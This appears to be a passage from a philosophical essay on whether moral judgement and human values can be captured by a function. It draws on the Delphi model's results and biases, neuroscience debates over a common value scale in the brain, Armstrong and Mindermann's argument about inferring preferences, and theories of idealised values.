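Machine learning can produce a finite rule without anyone having to state it. The most direct test for moral judgement is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities first released in October 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The researchers took the idea from John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could collect people's judgements about many cases and look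 for the patterns behind them.

The researchers began with UNICORN, a version of an 11-billion-parameter Google language model with extra training on questions about common sense. They trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by crowdworkers, mostly educated white Americans. Delphi takes a short description and returns a verdict. Small changes in the description can reverse it:

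| Situation | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Throwing a ball | It's okay |
| Throwing a metal ball | It's dangerous |
| Throwing a meat ball | It's rude |

On examples it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts 92.8% of the time. Without special training, GPT-3 managed 60.2% and GPT-4 79.5%. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so the comparison is little help in judging current systems. Two other results are more relevant to the argument about patterns. When trained on only a thousandth of the examples, at most about 1,700, Delphi still reached 86.9%, which would be impossible if the verdicts had no more pattern than a random table. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations that added context to simple acts. Delphi's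 verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5% of cases.

The training data give particularists some support. When the researchers trained the model only on simple acts such as "speaking", it scored 87.1%. When they mixed in acts with context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", it scored 89.7%, although this training set was a seventh of the size. Judgements about isolated acts alone were evidently a poorer guide to acts in context.

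Delphi is a code in a strict sense. Its 11 billion numbers fit on a memory stick, and a clerk with enough time could work out its verdicts by arithmetic without having any moral views. But nobody can find a principle by reading those numbers. There seems to have been a pattern to learn, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith claimed, but Garfield seems to be wrong that anything learnable must be simple enough to state.

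However, the experiment doesn't refute shapelessness, because that thesis is about an outsider who lacks evaluative concepts and has to find the pattern in non-evaluative facts alone. Delphi's inputs contain words such as "save" and "please" rather than physical descriptions, and the underlying model had already read a vast amount of human writing, which is full of praise and blame. Testing the thesis would require a system that had never encountered evaluative language.

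### Where Delphi went wrong

McDowell predicted that any code would eventually give a verdict that strikes people as wrong, and Delphi gave many. Jiang and colleagues use "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query that people can reason through but Delphi may get wrong. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors to the public website also easily got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the site added a disclaimer within days.

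To measure such biases, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 combinations overall, but 6.1% of those about groups defined by social and economic position, such as poor or homeless people. The overall rate dropped to 0.2% when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right". Delphi had apparently confused what people think is right with how the world is. It also classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

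The researchers tried two repairs. They trained Delphi further on judgements about queries it had got wrong, which reduced the rejections from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid system that breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts, and adds verdicts from ten explicit moral principles, including one against killing. It then looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Here principles are used to catch some of the worst mistakes in judgement, not to replace judgement in every case, which is the use particularists object to.

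Other critics doubt that Delphi's training data captured moral judgement. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi calls it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice, not a moral verdict. Similarly, whether you should do your homework may depend on what you want, what you are trying to achieve or what the rules are, and only the last makes it an ethical question. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports the further objection that an average of people's moral judgements "is not inherently correct". Delphi codifies what a particular group of Americans tended to say, so even a perfect copy of their verdicts would include any mistakes they made.

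High agreement with people may also be weak evidence of good judgement. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios, which may not test the reasoning that models need in real use. A system could score well on typical cases and still fail on unusual ones, where McDowell expected codes to break down.

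### Judging new cases by their similarity to old ones

A few philosophers have brought machine learning into the debate about particularism. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* questions Jonathan Dancy's radical particularism on both logical and empirical grounds, and notes that the debate has implications for AI research. Machine learning appeals to particularists partly because a learner doesn't always have to form a general rule before judging a new case. It can compare the case directly with ones it already knows, which sometimes works better than generalising first.

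The simplest method of this kind stores every past case with its verdict, finds the one most similar to the new case, and copies that case's verdict. This is a finite rule, even though it contains no principle about killing or promises. Its verdicts depend on how it measures similarity. If it counts matching words, "killing a bear to please a child" is almost the same as "killing a bear to save a child", and it gets the wrong answer. To get the right one, it has to treat killing a bear to please a child as more like "kicking a dog for fun", though the two descriptions share few words.

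Writing down the right measure of similarity would already codify most of what matters. Delphi's developers didn't have to do this, because the model learned a serviceable measure from human writing and crowdworkers' verdicts. This fits McDowell's view that moral judgement depends on a shared sense of what is similar to what, though he didn't expect that anyone could copy that sense, even roughly, into a model's 11 billion parameters.

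## Do facts about a person's brain settle which function represents their values?

A person's verdicts come from their brain, as Delphi's come from its 11 billion parameters. If neurons gave every option a number, and people always chose the option with the highest number, the function those neurons compute would be a natural candidate for the physical function that values are claimed to reduce to. This works only if the brain contains such a function and that function is what we mean by the person's values.

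### Evidence for a common scale

Choosing between watching a film and playing tennis is harder than choosing between one sip of water and ten, because a film and a game of tennis differ in more than one way. Levy and Glimcher (2012) argued in *The root of all value* that the brain compares different kinds of reward by converting them to a single scale, which researchers call a common currency.

Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, look for this scale with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They use a volunteer's choices to estimate how much various rewards are worth to that person, then look for brain regions where activity rises with the estimate. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 such studies. Activity mostly rose with value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the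 forehead, and in the ventral striatum, deeper in the brain. In some other regions, it rose with value in some studies and fell in others.

This overlap doesn't establish a common scale, since one region could hold separate scales for food and money. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes a stricter test, in which people traded money against seeing attractive faces. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked each person's exchange rate between the two. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) offered people lotteries that they either saw or heard. A program trained to predict a lottery's value from brain activity on the visual trials could also predict it on the spoken ones, and vice versa.

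Recordings from single neurons in monkeys give similar evidence, especially in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons there that respond to the smell of a juice, but less strongly once the monkey has drunk its fill of it. The smell is the same, so the neurons seem to track what the juice is worth to the monkey at the time. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* lists neurons that encode the value of an offer regardless of the alternatives, and notes that electrical stimulation of the region changes what monkeys choose.

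There is also a theoretical argument for a common scale of value, called the "How else?" argument in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026). A brain that stored a separate exchange rate for every pair of 50 goods would need 1,225 rates, and would have to revise 49 of them whenever one food turned out to be less nourishing than expected. With a common scale, it would need 50 numbers and would have to revise only one.

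### Hayden and Niv's case against it

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can compute values when it has to, but doubt that it normally does. They cite the economist Milton Friedman's comparison of people to a skilled billiards player, who plays as if he knew geometry but needn't know any. People may likewise choose as if they were comparing numbers without actually doing so.

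They mainly object that the experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value. People pay more attention to a better option, for example, and reach for it more vigorously. A brain region that controls attention could therefore look like one that computes value.

Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the recordings from monkeys. In the experiment that first reported value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This looks like the result of a comparison rather than an input to it. Other neurons in the region fire less for better options, and most show no relation to value. Some of the apparent value neurons might just signal which option is present. If the strengths of a neuron's responses to three juices are unrelated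 to the monkey's preferences, they can fall in any of six orders, so one such neuron in six will match the monkey's ranking by chance and another one in six will reverse it.

Hayden and Niv propose a more demanding test. If neurons encode value on a common scale, their response to two 0.05 ml offers of juice together should resemble their response to a single 0.10 ml offer, even if the monkey has never seen that pair before. Neurons that only identify the offers would not be expected to respond this way. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had done this experiment.

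Good choices don't require anyone to add up values. When a swarm of bees needs a new home, each scout checks only three or four of the roughly 20 features that matter, and checks them badly. Scouts that find a good site recruit others, and the swarm chooses the site that gains support fastest. An observer could find activity in the swarm that correlates with a site's quality, although no bee computes that quality.

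A brain could also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some reinforcement learning methods strengthen actions that turn out better than expected and weaken the others, and can end with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always picks the third action, but nobody could tell from the strengths that the fourth is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

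People sometimes behave as this account predicts. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, apparently because they had got used to preferring it to the option it was paired with. If they had stored the average value of each option, they would have tended to choose the rewarding one.

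### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have produced evidence for both sides. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) offered two monkeys drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability that the drink would arrive. Each drink appeared as two bars, one for each feature. A taller bar was better in some colours, and a shorter bar in others. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two drinks' sweetness bars were of different kinds, but not when the sweetness and probability bars of the same drink were. This suggests that they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, instead of first working out a total value for each drink.

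The 322 neurons that Perkins and Rich recorded are consistent with this account. At any moment, about 10% of them tracked both features of the chosen drink, while 20–30% tracked just one. When a monkey looked at one drink's sweetness bar, neurons that fired more if that drink was sweeter tended to fire less if the other drink was sweeter. However, Perkins and Rich note that the evidence for combined values is stronger in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and that a brain may need such values when two options have no features in common.

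The best new evidence for value neurons comes from the amygdala. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Suppose a monkey likes 0.4 ml of juice for certain exactly as much as a 60% chance of 0.6 ml. The gamble yields 0.36 ml on average, so a neuron that encoded average amounts would respond differently to the two offers, while one that encoded the monkey's own valuation would respond equally to both.

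While the monkeys chose between offers, 28 of 233 neurons responded to both the size and the probability of the first offer. In 16 of those 28, the point at which the neuron responded equally to two offers varied with the point at which the monkey was indifferent between them. The mean difference between the two points was only 0.008 on a scale of probability, but the standard deviation was 0.29, so the match was loose in many individual cases. Because the only reward was juice, the experiment supports a single scale for amounts and probabilities, but not yet one for comparing juice with safety or company.

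Experiments that interfere with the brain also give conflicting results. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex changes monkeys' choices, but *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off part of it in rats did not change the rats' choices. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (2025) reanalyses several sets of learning experiments in people and finds no sign of the standard process for learning values from rewards. Instead, people seemed to keep recent results in mind and otherwise repeat what they had done before.

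Sripada's article replies point by point to Hayden and Niv. He argues that a brain that learns actions directly still uses a common scale while it learns, because it has to judge whether the latest results, counting food and safety together, were better or worse than before. He concedes that people who use a rule of thumb, such as comparing cars on price alone, don't compare total values. But he cites evidence that they choose between rules of thumb according to how well each has worked, and he counts this as valuation too.

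Sripada also separates the economists' utility function, which summarises consistent preferences, from a mechanism that produces preferences. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has a better personality, and candidate B, who works harder. When a third candidate who closely resembles A joins, about half of the employers still choose B, while the rest split between A and the newcomer. Employers now choose B about twice as often as A, although neither candidate has changed. Sripada attributes this to shifts in the employers' attention. B gains when they think about hard work, while A and the newcomer share the gain when they think about personality.

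This is a good defence of a common scale, but it makes the scale less useful for identifying values with a function in the brain. If the common scale operates only during learning, the brain afterwards stores tendencies to act rather than the worth of each outcome. And if an option's score depends on what else is available and where attention goes, the score isn't a fixed judgement of how good that option is. We could make the function depend on attention and recent events too, but Hayden and Niv warn that a value that can shift with every recent event explains nothing beyond those events.

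Sripada describes the evidence as contested. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, an August 2026 review, lists whether choices always require a combined value as an unresolved controversy.

### Same behaviour, opposite values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why inferring the function from what people do, instead of finding it in the brain, is harder than it seems. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a **planner**, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. We observe the actions, but not R or the planner.

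Compare a rational agent, who always picks the option with the highest reward, with an anti-rational agent, who always picks the lowest. Give the second agent the opposite reward function, −R:

| Options | R | Rational agent's choice | −R | Anti-rational agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train or taxi | 7 or 4 | Train | −7 or −4 | Train |
| Tea or coffee | 2 or 5 | Coffee | −2 or −5 | Coffee |
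| Tell the truth or lie | 6 or 1 | Tell the truth | −6 or −1 | Tell the truth |

The anti-rational agent hates honesty but fails every time it tries to lie. More observations won't tell it apart from the rational agent, because the two act alike in every possible situation. The same construction works for any planner, including one with ordinary human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner.

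A helper that accounts for this uncertainty can't do well. Suppose it must press one of two buttons, which are worth 1 and 0 under R, and −1 and 0 under −R. If it picks the wrong reward function, it loses 1 compared with pressing the other button. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 0.5 under either function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that a helper that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible one.

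### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. The anti-rational explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the sensible one.

Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the sensible one:

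| Explanation | How the person acts | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Pursues goals, with human biases | Health, friends, comfort and so on |
| Reversed | Defeats their own goals, with the same biases reversed | The opposite of all these things |
| Pure habit | Follows a fixed list of responses | Nothing |
| Perfect success | Does whatever is most rewarding at that moment | To do exactly what they in fact do |

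Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do has a million digits. Each explanation predicts all this behaviour, so none can be much shorter than that. Pure habit and perfect success each require only this program and a few more instructions. The sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. To separate their wants from this bias, we would have to know how much those digits changed each price. If describing this and all the other biases takes another 50,000 digits, a rule that favours simplicity will reject the sensible explanation.

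Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. A critic could reply that the shortest program for human behaviour might already contain separate parts for wants and planning, so that identifying them would add little to its length. Even then, simplicity couldn't distinguish the sensible explanation from its reverse. The measure also depends on the programming language. The sensible explanation could be the shortest in a language designed for the purpose, but choosing that language would require already knowing which explanation is sensible.

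### Reading the whole algorithm

Looking inside a person's head should help to identify their values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds cards that lose to only one possible hand. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold, which means giving up, or call, in which case they compare cards and the better hand wins the money. She calls. She may want Bob's money and think she will probably win because her cards are so good. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think she will lose because he is so confident.

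If Alice were a program, we could check whether she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or calculates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that. Suppose the number in the second version represents Alice's chance of losing. The same calculation then describes someone who wants the money and thinks that confident players are bluffing. Neurons aren't labelled, so a complete map of Alice's brain would leave us with the same problem. If a neuron fires more for the options that a monkey chooses, we naturally take its firing to represent how much the monkey wants them. This assumes that monkeys tend to go after what they want, which is false if the anti-rational explanation is correct.

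### What modest assumptions can do

Nobody seriously believes that people hate everything they pursue, and we can rule out such an anti-rational agent by assuming only that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. This doesn't rule out perfect success, so we also have to assume that people sometimes make mistakes and that they want much the same things from one day to the next.

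Assumptions like these can help a lot in working out what a person values. Someone might buy a cake whenever they pass the bakery, but usually take a longer route home to avoid it. If we assume that people plan fairly sensibly but give in to temptation, the detour is good evidence that they would rather not eat the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences together with biases of this kind. They hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

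They call these assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable and can't be learned from observation alone. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 about a well-known puzzle involving gambles, the participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The assumptions also matter in practice. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, one assumption implies that they wanted it, and another implies that the advert overrode what they wanted.

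This isn't evidence against supervenience, because once we fix a rule for interpreting brains, two people in the same physical state and surroundings have the same values. A materialist can add that the ordinary meaning of "want" supplies much of the rule, since someone who always acted against a supposed desire wouldn't really have it. But reducing values to physical facts still requires saying which of those facts make something a value.

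### Choices, feelings and evolution

The simplest theory is **revealed preference**, which the economist Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. It assumes that people choose rationally and treats their choices as their preferences. This is often a reasonable approximation in economics, but it can't account for mistakes. For example, someone who loses a chess game they could have won may still have wanted to win.

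Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) argues more generally that preferences contain too little information to define values, because they record only which option someone picks and nothing about what led to the choice. In one psychological test, children point at a tray with two treats or a tray with five, and get the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. Their choices fit a preference for fewer treats, but surely none of them wants fewer.

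Preferences without reasons also give little guidance in new situations. American law once gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Sotala suggests that this made air travel possible while hardly weakening landowners' position. Someone who knew that landowners had preferred unlimited control, but not why, couldn't have worked this out.

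Sotala instead defines values in terms of learning and emotion. He suggests that the brain groups together situations that have led to rewards, and that these groups become concepts that people value for their own sake. The pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept would then encode, at least partly, the brain's expected return. Such feelings change roughly as an expected return should. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but start to like it when their bodies lack salt. Someone who was assaulted on a street may become afraid at the thought of walking there.

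But the brain contains more than one candidate for this role. Wanting and liking depend on different processes, and people can want things they don't enjoy. Sotala mostly focuses on liking, because a want without any liking seems closer to a compulsion. He acknowledges this is a preliminary conjecture based on intuition. The intuition is plausible, but it is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and no brain scan could confirm it. Feelings can also mislead. Someone who is afraid of snakes may come to dread zoos, and then any invitation that could lead to one, without thinking there is anything bad about invitations.

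Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values back to what living things need to survive. Living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die, so events can be good or bad for them, unlike for a billiard ball. Natural selection has given animals internal substitutes for selection itself. An animal's dislike of bitterness, for example, can make it spit out a poisonous berry before the berry kills it.

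This explains well why creatures have values at all, but it doesn't mean that a person's values are whatever helps them survive and reproduce. Taste is a proxy for what is good for the body, but people care about the taste itself. They enjoy sweeteners with no calories, and they use contraception knowing that it prevents pregnancy. Armstrong and Mindermann also reject the idea that human goals are roughly the same as what evolution selects for.

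Heylighen also argues that nobody could specify a complete utility function. Someone shopping for a lamp might care about 24 things, including price, safety and elegance, and couldn't say exactly how elegant a lamp is or how much elegance matters. Heylighen concludes that if the criteria interact, no physically possible computer could evaluate every outcome. But a compact rule could replace a list of outcomes, just as it can replace the 10⁹⁰-row table. Heylighen prefers the view that people try to keep many variables within acceptable limits. A function can express this too, for example by assigning 1 to every state within the limits and 0 to every other state.

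### What people would value under better conditions

Some philosophers look beyond people's present choices and feelings to what they would value in better circumstances. David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) gives an influential version of this view. Lewis holds that to value something is to want to want it, so an addict who desires a drug but wishes they didn't does not value it. Something is a value for us if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, that is, when imagining as vividly and completely as possible what it would be like for it to come about.

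Lewis's theory is reductive because it explains values entirely in terms of psychological dispositions. If materialism is true, physical facts about people determine those dispositions. Lewis's theory also explains how people can be wrong about their values. Someone might think they value fame, but stop wanting to want it once they fully imagine living without privacy.

The theory doesn't guarantee one function for everybody because, as Lewis accepted, people with different dispositions could value different things even when fully acquainted with them. Vivid imagination also probably doesn't always improve judgement. A patient who imagined every cut of a life-saving operation might no longer want to want it.

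Other theories idealise people in further ways, for example by appealing to what someone would value if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned without error, and had unlimited time to reflect and make their views consistent. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that the many ways to idealise a person can lead to different values, and that nothing about the person seems to make one of those ways the right one.

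Suppose a person isn't sure how much animals matter compared with people. One idealised version of her spends ten years studying moral arguments and decides that they matter almost equally. Another spends ten years working with animals and decides that they matter a great deal, but less than people do. A third hears the same arguments as the first in a different order and rejects them. Facts about her present brain, together with the details of each process, could determine all three results exactly, but they wouldn't determine which version's conclusion should represent her values.

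If we asked the three versions to choose the best process, each might recommend the one that produced it. Asking what she would choose today would rely on the same judgement that the idealisation was supposed to improve. Ruling out brainwashing helps, but people can disagree about where persuasion ends and brainwashing begins.

One might hope that the reasonable idealisations mostly agree. They probably would about many things, such as whether the airport passenger would rather arrive unhurt. Where they disagree, we could keep one function for each, as with the lawyer's and the clarinettist's careers. But someone still has to decide which idealisations are reasonable enough to include, and a complete description of the person's brain would not settle that.
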